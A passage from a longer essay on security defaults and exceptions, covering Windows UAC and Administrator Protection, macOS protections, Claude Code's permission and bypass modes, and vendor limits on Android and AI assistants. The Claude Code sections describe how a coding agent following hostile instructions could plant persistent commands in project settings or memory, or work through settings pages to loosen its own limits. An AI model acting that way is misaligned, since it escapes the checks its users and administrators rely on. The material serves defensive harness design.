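Microsoft looked for a middle setting. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* (2009), written on behalf of the Windows 7 team, describes a test version given to two groups of ordinary users. Half saw every prompt, as in Vista. The other half saw prompts when programs tried to change the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. People became irritated if they saw more than two prompts in a session. More than two appeared in about 15% of sessions with every prompt on and 4% with the quieter setting. Microsoft made the quieter setting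 the default.

To reduce the prompts, Microsoft introduced automatic elevation, which let selected Windows programs gain administrator rights without asking. The exception covered only programs that Microsoft had chosen and written, but it applied no matter who was using them or why, so malware could get a trusted program to act on its behalf. Google's Project Zero security research team reports that malware regularly gains administrator rights through known weaknesses in User Account Control. The team cites a public collection of 81 techniques, some of which still work on the latest version of Windows 11. Users could go back to seeing every prompt, but few changed the default.

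Microsoft felt little pressure to close these gaps because it didn't classify User Account Control as a security boundary. DeVaan argued that malware had to be running already to exploit the quieter setting, and that clever malware would avoid anything that needed administrator rights. He also reported no meaningful difference in infection rates between the two groups. That comparison is weak evidence that the setting was safe, because malware authors had no reason yet to target an exception that existed only in a test version.

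The Windows 7 test version also let a program turn off the prompts without asking the user. Many readers of DeVaan's post wanted Windows to ask before changing that setting. One compared the program to a visiting child, who may take a drink from the fridge without asking but shouldn't remove the lock from a bedroom door. Another doubted that the extra prompt would help, because a hostile installer usually gets administrator rights anyway when the user approves it. That is true of installers, but the prompt could still help against malware running with only ordinary rights. Microsoft soon gave in, and the finished Windows 7 asks the user before changing the setting.

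The extra prompt barely inconvenienced users, since people rarely change the setting. An agent's maker can apply the same rule by requiring separate approval for any change to the agent's limits, even in a mode that automatically approves everything else.

### Administrator Protection

Microsoft's intended replacement for this design is called Administrator Protection. Under User Account Control, an administrator's ordinary programs and privileged programs run under one account and share its files and settings. This gives malware with ordinary rights ways to interfere with the privileged programs. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a stricter arrangement:

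1. The user signs in and works with ordinary rights.
2. If a program needs administrator rights, Windows asks the user to approve and to confirm their identity, for example with a fingerprint.
3. Windows takes the rights from a hidden account that it created for this purpose. That account has its own files and settings, and no password that anyone could steal.
4. The rights go only to the program that asked, and Windows destroys them when the program ends.

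Automatic elevation is gone, so even Microsoft's own programs need approval. Each exception covers one program for one run. Windows can also log who requested elevation, for which program, and whether the request succeeded, but someone has to turn on event collection.

Microsoft invited Google Project Zero to examine the feature before release and promised to fix what it found. Project Zero's researcher found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. Some were old weaknesses of User Account Control, while others came from the new code. Microsoft fixed all nine, either before the October 2025 release or in later security updates. The researcher had known about the behaviour behind one of them for years but saw no point in reporting it while Microsoft didn't treat User Account Control as a boundary. So a vendor's promise to fix flaws also affects which flaws researchers report to it.

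Compatibility proved harder. By 1 December 2025, Microsoft had disabled the feature because of a problem with applications. The researcher thought this problem was probably unrelated to the nine flaws. Microsoft brought the feature back for testers in March 2026, off by default, according to its *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). It began to reach ordinary users in late August, and Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), published in September, still listed it as off by default. Organisations can turn it on through Intune or Group Policy, Microsoft's other tool for managing settings.

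Microsoft also withdrew its promise to fix reported bugs in the feature. Its guide, as of April 2026, made that commitment and called the feature a new security boundary. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, later listed another way around the feature and rated it high severity. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) then stated that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary", without giving a reason. Microsoft may still fix such flaws, but buyers can no longer count on it.

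Much of the difficulty comes from programs that assume an administrator's rights and files are always available. A program's settings don't carry over to the hidden account, and neither do the user's sign-ins to company services. In its April guide, Microsoft advised against using the feature on computers that need Hyper-V virtual machines or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Programmers use both, and some agent sandboxes depend on the same technology, so people may have to choose between protecting administrator rights and containing an agent. If the feature prevented an application from updating, Microsoft advised disabling it temporarily and restarting. Approvals are narrow in this design, but fixing one incompatible program can mean turning off protection for the whole computer and having to remember to turn it back on.

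A Google Project Zero researcher thought Microsoft should have been bolder with Administrator Protection, because building it on User Account Control carried over almost 20 years of unfixed weaknesses. The researcher would have preferred a system that granted specific extra access for certain tasks, but suspected that compatibility ruled this out. The researcher still expected Administrator Protection to improve security if Microsoft turned it on by default, which the company has not yet done.

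### Apple's two kinds of effort

System Integrity Protection, which Apple introduced in 2015, stops even the root account from changing protected parts of macOS. To disable it, a user has to restart the Mac into its recovery system, open a terminal there, run a command and restart again. Malware running in ordinary macOS can't do this, even with root access. Apple tells developers to disable the protection only temporarily, for testing.

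Apple can demand this much effort because few people ever need the exception. Ordinary applications have no reason to change those parts of the system. If a sandbox blocked a programmer's compiler every week and were this hard to turn off, people would choose another product.

Gatekeeper interrupts people more often. It checks downloaded apps for a known developer's signature and for evidence that Apple has scanned them for malware. Until 2024, users could override it by Control-clicking the app and choosing to open it. Apple removed this shortcut in macOS Sequoia. Users now have to try to open the app, go to the privacy and security page in System Settings, click the "Open Anyway" button and enter their password. The button stays there for about an hour. The exception covers only that app but lasts indefinitely.

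These extra steps give people time to reconsider, and they make it harder for a fake installer to trick someone with one line of instructions. But a patient attacker can still talk someone through them. The steps for disabling System Integrity Protection are more valuable because running software can't complete them for the user. An agent that can click and type could work through a settings page, so a harness maker shouldn't assume that a few extra clicks will stop it from changing its own limits.

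### When exceptions should end

Temporary exceptions tend to become permanent because nobody remembers to remove them. In 2026, Microsoft set an end date for one. Its updates had tightened the rules for administrator rights, and sign-ins then failed on some computers that organisations had cloned without giving each copy its own identity. Microsoft's *Hardening administrative actions* describes a workaround that weakens the new protection and expires at the end of 2027. Organisations can keep working while they repair the machines, but they have to finish before it expires.

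An off switch should also be easy to reverse. Users who turned off Smart App Control, which blocks untrusted programs on Windows, used to need a clean installation of Windows to turn it back on. This may have discouraged some people from turning it off, but anyone who needed a brief exception was likely to lose the protection for good. Windows 11 now lets people turn it on or off without reinstalling.

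A vendor that strengthens a default also has to decide what to do about old exceptions. In October 2026, Microsoft began turning on memory integrity, which keeps untrusted code out of the Windows kernel, on more computers. Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* says that memory integrity stays off wherever someone has explicitly disabled it. This respects people's decisions, but it also preserves an exception that someone made years ago to use a device they no longer own.

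Asking users again about settings they chose earlier is a reasonable compromise. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it kept the settings of users who had chosen another mode. On several plans, those users see one prompt asking whether they want to switch, and their setting stays the same if they decline. A maker could handle old exceptions to a sandbox the same way, showing users what each one permits and asking whether they still need it.

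### Modes that remove an agent's checks

Claude Code has a mode called bypassPermissions, in which the agent runs almost everything without asking the user. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. The command-line flag that starts it includes the word "dangerously".

A few checks remain. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that rules denying an action still apply in every mode. Claude Code also asks before running commands that would delete the entire disk or the user's home folder. Anthropic describes this prompt as a circuit breaker against model error, but users can turn it off too. Users can't switch to the mode by pressing a key unless they have enabled it in advance.

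A switch that only makes an exception available should leave everything else unchanged. In Claude Code, making the bypass available in advance also affects planning mode, in which the agent explores a project and proposes changes before it edits any files. Normally, either a classifier or the user reviews the riskier commands the agent runs while planning. In a terminal session where the bypass is available, those commands run with almost no review, even though the user has chosen to plan first.

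The sandbox has a separate switch, so a programmer can turn off the questions and still limit which files and addresses the agent's commands can reach. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI offered a flag that removed both the approvals and the sandbox. Separate switches are better because someone who is tired of questions may not mind the sandbox. Combining them repeats Vista's mistake of making people give up more protection than they wanted to.

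| Exception | Who can make it | What it covers | How long it lasts | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic elevation in Windows 7 | Microsoft, in advance | Selected Windows programs | Until someone chooses the stricter setting | None |
| Approval under Administrator Protection | The user | One program | Until the program ends | Confirming identity |
| Disabling System Integrity Protection | Someone who can start the Mac's recovery system | The whole system | Until someone turns it back on | A command and two restarts |
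| Overriding Gatekeeper | The user | One app | Indefinitely | A visit to System Settings and a password |
| Bypass mode in Claude Code | The user, unless an administrator has disabled it | Almost all of the agent's prompts | One session, or every session if saved as a setting | One flag |

Data on how many people use such modes are indirect. Anthropic found that over 40% of experienced users' sessions ran without manual approval, but that figure covers every way of approving automatically, so the share using bypass mode is probably lower. The 80 reports of damaged files in which users had told the agent not to ask can't be used to estimate the share either, because nobody knows how many similar sessions went well. Agent users seem more willing to give up prompts than Vista's users were, perhaps because agents ask much more often.

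Auto mode gives people who want fewer interruptions an alternative to removing every check, much as Windows 7's middle setting did. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to turn it on themselves at launch. Now that it is the default, they have less reason to bypass every check. A maker could test this by comparing the share of sessions in bypass mode before and after the change.

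### Settings that an administrator can lock

An organisation may not want its employees to have this choice. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a policy that an administrator can install in a system folder or deliver through a management service. The policy overrides user settings, project settings and any settings the user types when starting Claude Code. A short policy can disable bypass mode, forbid the agent to read a folder of secrets, and make Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules.

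For a few settings, a user's stricter choice still applies. For example, either an administrator or a user can turn off the feature that lets a classifier approve commands during planning, and neither can override the other's decision to turn it off. A good general rule for exceptions is that anyone may tighten a limit, but only the person responsible for it may loosen it.

Where a policy is stored also affects who can change it. Ordinary Windows users can edit part of the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings. Any program running under a user's account, including an agent, could therefore change a policy stored there. Claude Code reads a policy from that part of the registry only if it finds none in a more trusted place, and it doesn't treat that location as controlled by an administrator.

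Administrators can still think they have locked a setting when they haven't. If an organisation delivers policies in several ways, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the highest-ranked source and ignores the others without warning. A ban on bypass mode in a lower-ranked file may therefore have no effect. A status command shows which sources apply.

A policy may not apply to every product that employees use. A policy file on a laptop doesn't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers. If an organisation requires Claude Cowork to run the whole agent inside its virtual machine, Claude Code can't find the laptop's policy there, because the stronger isolation excludes the administrator's rules for the agent along with the user's private files. An administrator should try a forbidden action in each product instead of relying on one successful test.

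### Why a project must not set its own limits

Three of the flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 let a downloaded project take effect before the user had agreed to trust it. In one case, Claude Code read the project's settings file too early. A programmer who opened a project to decide whether it was safe could therefore be exposed to its effects before making that decision.

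Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent. It advises other makers to treat opening a project, loading its settings or accepting a connection from the same computer as suspiciously as a request from the internet. A stranger may have written local files, even though they can feel trustworthy because they are already on the machine.

A person who agrees to trust a folder has rarely read everything in it, so Claude Code restricts what a project can change even after the person trusts it. If a project's settings specify bypass mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and starts the session in the mode that prompts the user before most actions. A project can't select auto mode either.

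A project can select some other modes, though, and its choice overrides the user's. One of them lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, and run common commands that move or delete them, without asking. A project could therefore start a session in that mode even if the user had chosen to approve each edit. The damage would mostly stay within the project, and a team may want all its members to use the same mode. But it would be safer if a project could only make the user's settings stricter.

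Bypass mode could also affect the project long after the user turns it off. It skips the prompts that normally protect the folder containing the project's Claude Code settings, so an agent that follows hostile instructions might leave behind a command or a permission rule that takes effect in a later, ordinary session. Anthropic warns of a similar danger with the agent's memory and with instruction files, because the agent reloads any hostile text in them each time it starts.

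The limits therefore need to be stored where the agent can't write, even when the user has turned off its prompts. A project may still have a legitimate need for an exception, for example to download packages from an unusual address. Its settings file can list that address as a request, which the harness shows to the user or sends to an administrator. If they agree, the harness should save the permission outside the project, in a place the agent can't access. The permission should apply only to that project and address, and should have an end date.

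## Answering developers and competitors who object

An exception helps someone whose work a limit occasionally blocks, but it does little for a company whose whole product depends on the access the limit removes. That company may also compete with the vendor that set the limit. Such companies usually make some mix of three complaints, and each needs different evidence and a different answer.

| Complaint | What to check | What would answer it |
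|---|---|---|
| The limit breaks legitimate work | Which task fails, and whether another supported way to do it exists | A new interface or a narrow exception |
| The vendor exempts itself | Whether its own products have access that competitors can't get | The same rule and the same interface for both |
| Security is a pretext for control | Whether a limit that gave the vendor less power would stop the same attacks | The narrower limit, or an outside body to run it |

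A vendor can profit from a limit that also protects people, so it is more useful to look for any part of the limit that adds to the vendor's power without stopping an attack than to guess at its executives' motives.

### Apple's sandbox rule for the Mac App Store

Since June 2012, Apple has required new apps in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox. A sandboxed app gets its own folder and can't use the user's files, camera or microphone unless the developer has declared the need in an entitlement, a permission embedded in the signed app. Apple reviews these declarations before it accepts the app. An app can also open a file that the user picks in the usual "Open" dialog, because macOS runs that dialog outside the app and gives the app access to whatever the user chose.

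That arrangement suits a drawing program or a game, but it worked much less well for programs that operate across the whole disk or inside other programs. TextExpander, which replaces abbreviations with stored text in whatever app the user is typing in, moved its next version out of the store. The text editor BBEdit and the web editor Coda left in 2014, and the design program Sketch followed in 2015. Sketch's makers partly blamed the sandbox, but they also complained about slow reviews and having no way to charge for upgrades.

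Some developers came back to the Mac App Store. Panic, the company behind Coda, brought its file-transfer program Transmit to the store in 2018 and explained that Apple had improved the sandbox enough for the store version to do nearly everything the other version did. BBEdit returned in April 2019, according to *Posts Tagged “Sandboxing”*, an index of posts on the Mac developer Michael Tsai's blog. The complaint about broken work was therefore justified, and Apple could answer much of it by improving the sandbox, though that took about six years. Others were still unhappy. *Apple's App Stores Have Failed Creative Apps* (2019) argued that creative professionals had rejected sandboxed programs altogether. It examined surveys of popular tools and found only one sandboxed program, which had 2% of the users in one category.

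Most developers would probably not have adopted the sandbox without Apple's rule. For *State of the Sandbox*, Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019) collected 8,366 free apps from Apple's store and 4,672 apps from MacUpdate, a download site that doesn't require sandboxing. They started each app, waited about 30 seconds and used macOS to check whether the app was running in the sandbox. In Apple's store, 93.5% of the apps were sandboxed, and nearly all the rest dated from before the rule. On MacUpdate, 10.9% were sandboxed.

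The two sites attract different kinds of software, which could explain some of that gap. But 173 apps appeared on both. Of these, 147 were sandboxed in the store, and 94 of those 147 were not sandboxed on MacUpdate. The developers of those 94 apps had already done most or all of the work of fitting them into a sandbox, and still shipped a version without one where Apple allowed it. Blochberger and colleagues didn't establish why. Some of the MacUpdate versions may have been out of date, and others may have had features that the sandbox ruled out.

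In *R+R*, Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study about five years later for the Mac software company MacPaw. They found the sandbox in 99.1% of store apps, 26.1% of MacUpdate apps and 17.8% of open-source apps. Voluntary use seems to have grown, although only 564 MacUpdate apps gave usable results and many older ones no longer ran. Neither study could count the apps that left the store because of the rule, so the 99.1% figure covers only apps whose developers accepted it.

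Blochberger and colleagues found that only Apple's own apps used private entitlements, which Apple doesn't document and forbids other developers to use. One of these entitlements lets an app open the database where macOS records which apps the user has allowed to use private data. Apple has to give some program this access so that users can change those permissions, but it has much less reason to give it to an app that competes with other companies' apps.

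It is harder to argue that this rule is a pretext, because an unhappy developer could leave the store and keep selling to Mac users. In April 2026, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Explainer: sandboxes* (2026), Apple still required the sandbox only for store apps, though macOS also applied a few of its privacy limits to other apps. Because developers can leave the store, the rule can't contain coding agents. These agents resemble TextExpander more than a drawing program, and their makers already distribute them outside the store.

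### Microsoft closes the Windows kernel to patching

For years, security companies altered the Windows kernel while it was running. For example, they redirected the table that routes programs' requests so that their code received each request first. Rootkits, a kind of malware that hides inside the kernel, did the same. In 2005, Microsoft barred the practice in the 64-bit versions of Windows. Its Kernel Patch Protection (PatchGuard) checks important parts of the kernel from time to time and crashes the computer if it finds a change. Microsoft did not add this protection to 32-bit Windows because too many existing programs relied on patching, whereas 64-bit Windows was new and had little software to break.

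Symantec and McAfee, the largest security companies of the time, objected in 2006, as Windows Vista approached, to PatchGuard, which stopped software from patching the Windows kernel. McAfee took out a full-page newspaper advertisement. Their products patched the kernel to block suspicious behaviour and to stop malware from switching them off. They also argued that attackers would get around PatchGuard anyway, and two researchers had published ways to do so in December 2005. Microsoft had just started selling its own security product, Windows Live OneCare, so the companies suspected that Microsoft wanted their customers.

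The European Commission, which had fined Microsoft in 2004 for abusing its market dominance, was already watching Vista. In October 2006, Microsoft promised security companies new interfaces but kept its ban on patching the kernel. It delivered the interfaces in 2008 with Vista's first service pack. They let a security product receive notice of each new process, stop that process from starting, and protect its own processes from being shut down.

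This answered the complaint about broken work well, but it came late, after customers had been running Vista for a year. Microsoft also maintained that its own security products had to obey PatchGuard, which, if true, refuted the charge that it had exempted itself. Another competitor, Sophos, said publicly that it could protect 64-bit Vista without patching the kernel, which suggests that the ban broke particular designs but still allowed competing products.

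### Did competition rules cause the CrowdStrike outage?

PatchGuard stopped companies from altering the kernel, but they could still load drivers, which are separate pieces of code that run inside it with the same power. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out new detection data for its driver that referred to 21 input values, while its software supplied only 20. The driver tried to read the missing value from memory it shouldn't have accessed. The same error in an ordinary program would have crashed only that program, but in a driver it crashed the whole computer. Because the driver loaded early during startup, many machines crashed at every restart until someone repaired them by hand.

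CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks.

A Microsoft spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company couldn't close off Windows the way Apple closes off macOS because of a 2009 understanding with the European Commission. Microsoft had promised to document the interfaces that its own security products use and make them available to competitors. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised a security concern with it about this.

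Microsoft's 2009 promise requires equal access but doesn't say how deep that access must go. Microsoft could have built an interface outside the kernel, moved its own Defender product onto it, and told other developers to do the same. Apple did something similar on the Mac. As Pastukhova and colleagues describe, Apple began moving outside developers from kernel extensions to system extensions in 2019. Each system extension can reach only one kind of resource. For example, an extension that filters network traffic can't open files.

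The promise did rule out one option, which was to remove competitors' drivers and leave Defender's in place. That would have prevented this crash, but it would also have made more computers dependent on Microsoft's driver, and a bad update to that driver could have done the same damage. The rules may have made it harder for Microsoft to close the kernel, because it had to build an alternative good enough for its own product. But they didn't cause the outage. CrowdStrike wrote the faulty update, failed to catch the error in testing and sent it to all its customers at once.

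After the 2024 outage, Microsoft started building a way for security products to run outside the Windows kernel. In July 2024, it explained that these products use kernel drivers to see events early, run fast and resist tampering, so a replacement has to do the same from outside the kernel. In June 2025, it announced that selected security companies would get a private preview of such a platform. It also required its security partners to release updates gradually, which would have limited the 2024 outage whether or not the driver ran in the kernel.

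Security companies immediately repeated the old complaints. ESET said that kernel access had to remain an option. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which sells network security, urged regulators to make sure that Microsoft didn't keep privileged access for itself. Microsoft could answer Prince by moving Defender onto the new platform on the same date as everyone else. That would also give ESET some evidence that the platform is good enough.

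### Android developer verification

Android users have always been able to sideload apps, which means installing them from outside Google's store. In August 2025, Google announced that Android would no longer install an app in the normal way unless its developer had proved their identity to Google and registered the app, wherever they distributed it. Apple's Gatekeeper makes a similar check on Macs.

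Forsythe (2025), in *Android developer verification*, explains Google's reasons using a scam common in Southeast Asia. A scammer calls, tells the victim that someone has broken into their bank account, and talks them through installing a "verification app" despite every warning. The app reads the phone's notifications, including the codes the bank sends, and the scammer empties the account. Google can take down the app, but the scammer can publish another immediately. Having to provide a real identity each time would make publishing a replacement slower and more expensive. Forsythe, who manages app safety for Android, reports that verification has worked well on Google Play but gives no figures.

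F-Droid, which distributes open-source apps, argued that Google's rule requiring developers to register would end the project. F-Droid said it can't force volunteer developers to register, and that registering their apps itself would amount to seizing the exclusive right to distribute them. This is a specific claim about legitimate work, and people can take it seriously without distrusting Google.

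The other complaint was about Google's control. The campaign Keep Android Open points out that Google already scans phones for malware regardless of who developed the apps, and that dissidents often can't register, though criminals can. The digital-rights group EFF noted that Google announced the rule while fighting a court order requiring it to stop punishing developers who use competing app stores. The file-sharing software company Nextcloud joined more than 30 organisations in an open letter against the plan. By the end of February 2026, over 40 organisations had signed, and TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* (2026) describes their fear that Google could disable any app on any Android phone.

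Google made two main concessions. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without showing government identification, and share apps with a limited number of devices. Experienced users can install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. Google's *Android developer verification*, from March 2026, sets out the steps:

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
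2. The user confirms that nobody is coaching them.
3. The user restarts the phone and signs in again, which cuts off any call or remote connection that a scammer is using.
4. After a wait of one day, the user confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The user can then install unregistered apps, for seven days or indefinitely, and sees a warning before each one.

The wait is well matched to the attack because phone scammers depend on urgency. It inconveniences enthusiasts only once, and programmers can skip it by installing apps from a computer with Android's debugging tool. Many enthusiasts still disliked it. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll in which 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open, though the respondents were readers of an Android news site who chose to vote.

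Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports that the advanced flow began to reach phones in August 2026, so Keep Android Open's charge that it existed only as a blog post and some mockups is now out of date. On 30 September, the rule took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for seven participating app stores, including Google's and Samsung's. Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that Google will extend the rule to all countries from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and reaching every other source over several months. Google has also raised the limit on hobbyist accounts from 20 devices to 50.

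By November, registered apps made up over 99% of Android installs. This figure addresses the fear that ordinary users would lose their apps, but not F-Droid's objection. A few hugely popular apps account for most installs, so thousands of small ones could be missing without changing the figure much. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reported that F-Droid was about to release a rewritten app in September. F-Droid's survival until then is little evidence against its prediction, because the rule didn't yet apply to it.

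The phone scam is real, and both the wait and the identity check would plausibly make it harder, so Google has a plausible security reason for them. But neither requires Google to be the only body that verifies developers. Independent organisations could check identities, as they already do for websites' security certificates, and Google could commit to revoking a registration only for malware or fraud. Keep Android Open is also right that Google could tighten or remove the advanced flow without releasing a new version of Android, because the flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google updates separately. These powers over verification, revocation and the advanced flow add nothing to the defence against the scam, and the objectors' best case is against them.

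### What the European Commission decided about AI assistants

A vendor that sells its own agent can expect all three complaints at once, because the access that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful. Google is in this position on Android, where its Gemini assistant competes with others. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) explains that Gemini could respond to a wake word, use the user's context and carry out tasks in other apps, while assistants that users installed mostly could not.

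The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms, requires companies designated as gatekeepers to give competitors the same access to operating-system features that their own services have. On 16 July 2026, the Commission specified what this means for Google and AI services in a decision covering eleven Android features. They include AppFunctions, the channel for actions that apps publish, and screen automation, in which the assistant operates an app in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Google must open all eleven free of charge, make them work as well for competitors as for itself, and add no extra friction. It must also give competitors any new function it gives Gemini in these features. Users still decide which features each assistant may use.

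Most of this is due with Android 18, by 1 August 2027, and support for several wake words at once is due a year later. The decision is binding, though Google can challenge it in court. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) adds that such proceedings don't lead to fines, because they only clarify what the law requires.

Article 6(7) of the Act allows a gatekeeper to restrict access to protect the integrity of the operating system, provided the measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. For five of the eleven features, the Commission accepted that Google may admit only assistants that meet published standards of privacy, security and integrity. The five features are AppFunctions and similar channels, screen automation, control of system settings, central access to data that apps store on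 the phone, and continuous awareness of what the user is doing. Google must publish final terms by 1 May 2027 and decide each application within four weeks. Independent certifiers, as well as Google, can assess assistants.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that this puts Google in charge of certifying its own competitors. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has evidence of serious harm to users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper can't refuse access just because it doesn't trust another company, since outsiders can't verify trust. It also held that the Act accepts protecting the system's integrity as a reason to refuse access, but not cybersecurity in general. The analysis suggests that the Commission may consider AI agents riskier than the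 connected devices in the Apple case.

If so, the Commission has a point. Headphones that misuse a connection can do limited harm, while an assistant that operates other apps could follow an attacker's hidden instructions inside a banking app. Some check before granting that access is reasonable, but the criteria are loose. One requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which two honest certifiers could judge differently. Another requires advanced reasoning capabilities, which have little obvious connection to safety and might exclude a simple assistant that does a few things reliably. The certification covers third-party apps, so Gemini gets the same features without passing it.

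Vendors can also equalize access by reducing it for everyone. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) predicted that Google would find it easiest to withdraw Gemini's special features from the EU, and pointed out that Apple was leaving its new Siri AI out of iOS 27 there. Withdrawing such features is consistent on security grounds. A vendor that thinks screen automation is too dangerous for any competitor's agent should at least consider whether its own agent should have it.

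The decision binds only Google, but the same article applies to Windows on PCs, which the Commission has also designated. macOS is not designated, so Apple could legally give its own agent better access on a Mac than it gives other companies' agents.

### What would make a vendor's limit credible

Someone judging a limit that an operating-system vendor has placed on agents can ask whether it meets these conditions:

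- The vendor names the attack that the limit is meant to stop and shows how the limit stops it. Google did the first part well with its account of the bank scam.
- The vendor's own agent faces the same limit from the same date, with the same defaults and the same number of prompts.
- A supported way to do legitimate work exists before the old way closes. Apple and Microsoft both closed first and repaired later.
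- The criteria for access are specific enough for an outsider to test, and someone other than the vendor hears appeals.
- The vendor can't quietly withdraw the exceptions that it offered to win people over.

Of these, applying the same limits to the vendor's own agent helps the most. If a limit stops that agent from doing ordinary work, the vendor's engineers will find out and have a reason to fix the interface. Equal treatment also makes the charge of pretext less plausible, since a limit that hampers both agents equally does little to win the vendor customers.

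A rule worded the same for every agent can still favor the vendor's own. Suppose a vendor forbids all agents to read the screen, but a built-in service collects the same information and passes it to the vendor's agent. That agent and a competitor's both obey the rule, but only the competitor's goes without the information. A tester should therefore compare results. On a new account, the tester gives both agents the same task, such as finding a flight number in an email and adding it to the calendar, and records which one succeeds and how many times each has to ask the user. Then the tester asks both to do something forbidden. If the vendor's agent succeeds where the other fails, the vendor has to justify the difference or remove it.

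Some system components, such as the program that changes privacy settings, will always need access that no agent should have. To keep this exception credible, the vendor can keep its own agent out of those components and make it request access through the same interface as other companies' agents.

Microsoft made a reasonable start by including its own GitHub Copilot CLI among the first agents with containers that administrators can restrict. If Windows ever requires containers, the harder test will be whether Microsoft's own assistants, including any built into Windows, must run in them too.

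## Measuring whether a default reduced harm

A limit can treat every competitor equally and still protect nobody. Its effect has to be measured, and the easiest figures to collect are usually the least informative.

| Measure | Example for an agent's sandbox | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often the protection is on | Share of sessions with the sandbox running | A sandbox with very loose rules still counts as on |
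| How often it blocks something | Connections refused per day | The number rises when attacks increase, or when the rules interrupt ordinary work |
| How often attacks succeed | Share of planted attacks that steal a test key | It covers only the attacks that somebody tried |
| How much harm remains | Keys stolen and files lost per 10,000 users, by any method | Many cases go unreported, and other causes change the number |

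A protection can be widely enabled and still fail to prevent harm. SELinux ran in permissive mode on Android 4.3, so it stopped no attacks there. User Account Control was on in most Vista sessions, but it did not stop malware from stealing the user's files.

Counts of blocked attacks depend on how many attacks arrive. Microsoft (2013) reported that its security products had blocked malware on nearly 17% of the computers running them in the first half of that year. Computers with Windows XP, Vista, 7 and 8 encountered malware at roughly similar rates, between 12% and 20%, but XP's infection rate was six times that of Windows 8. Encounter rates alone would not have revealed this difference in safety.

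### Windows XP and the Blaster worm

Microsoft included a firewall in Windows XP in 2001 but left it off by default. In mid-July 2003, it patched a flaw in a Windows service that accepts requests from other computers. A researcher published working attack code by 26 July, and on 11 August a worm called Blaster, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began to spread. It could infect an unpatched computer without any further mistake by the user, and it infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week. Another worm, Welchia, exploited the same flaw within days.

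Blaster infected far more computers than early estimates suggested. According to TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*, Microsoft detected the worm on more than 16 million computers that connected to its update service from January 2004. About 8 million of them then installed the patch and used the removal tool.

XP's firewall, when turned on, would have stopped Blaster. But eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* assumed that most readers had turned the firewall off because it interfered with programs and local networks and had almost no settings to adjust.

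Within days of the outbreak, Microsoft decided to ship new copies of XP with the firewall on. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft To Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported that Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy, still thought the original choice had probably been right for 2001. Computers already in use had to wait for Service Pack 2 (SP2), a large update. Thurrott's *Windows XP SP2* (2004) reported that compatibility problems had delayed it from the middle of 2004 to late summer. Meanwhile, a new worm, Sasser, was spreading. Thurrott thought SP2 could have helped to contain it, so the compatibility work also left computers exposed for longer.

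Windows XP Service Pack 2 came out in August 2004 with an improved firewall that blocked incoming connections and was on in almost every configuration. Microsoft explained in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* that people had trouble finding security features, or ignored them for fear of breaking something, so it had switched many of them on.

The fear that the update would break programs was reasonable. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government notice, advised people to back up their data first because the update might harm some programs. ITPro Today's *Windows XP SP2 Postmortem* describes widespread problems with Microsoft's own database, SQL Server, and with companies' in-house programs. Administrators could usually get these programs working by changing the firewall's settings or turning it off. Some security professionals replied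 that the programs had never worked securely.

AssetMetrix, a Canadian company that tracked businesses' computers, estimated that SP2 would cause problems on about one XP machine in ten. CDRinfo's *SP2 Said To Cause Problems In 10 Percent of Windows XP PCs* (2004) explains that AssetMetrix compared the programs on 44,000 machines with Microsoft's lists of software that had, or might have, trouble with the update, so the figure is a forecast rather than a count of failures. Businesses were more pessimistic. Half of the US companies in a survey reported in InternetNews' *Enterprise Foot-Dragging on XP SP2* expected the update to disrupt them.

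Microsoft gave organisations a tool that blocked automatic installation of SP2 for 240 days. Redmond Channel Partner's *Slow Corporate Rollout for Windows XP SP2* (2005) reports that this grace period ended on 12 April 2005. Shortly before then, AssetMetrix studied 136,000 PCs at 251 North American corporations and found SP2 on only 24% of the XP machines, so about three quarters did not yet have Microsoft's new default. According to eWeek's *Push Is Coming to Shove for XP SP2 Deployment*, 7% of the companies had actively adopted the update, 40% were avoiding it, and 52% had no policy on it.

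### Why infection rates by Windows version mislead

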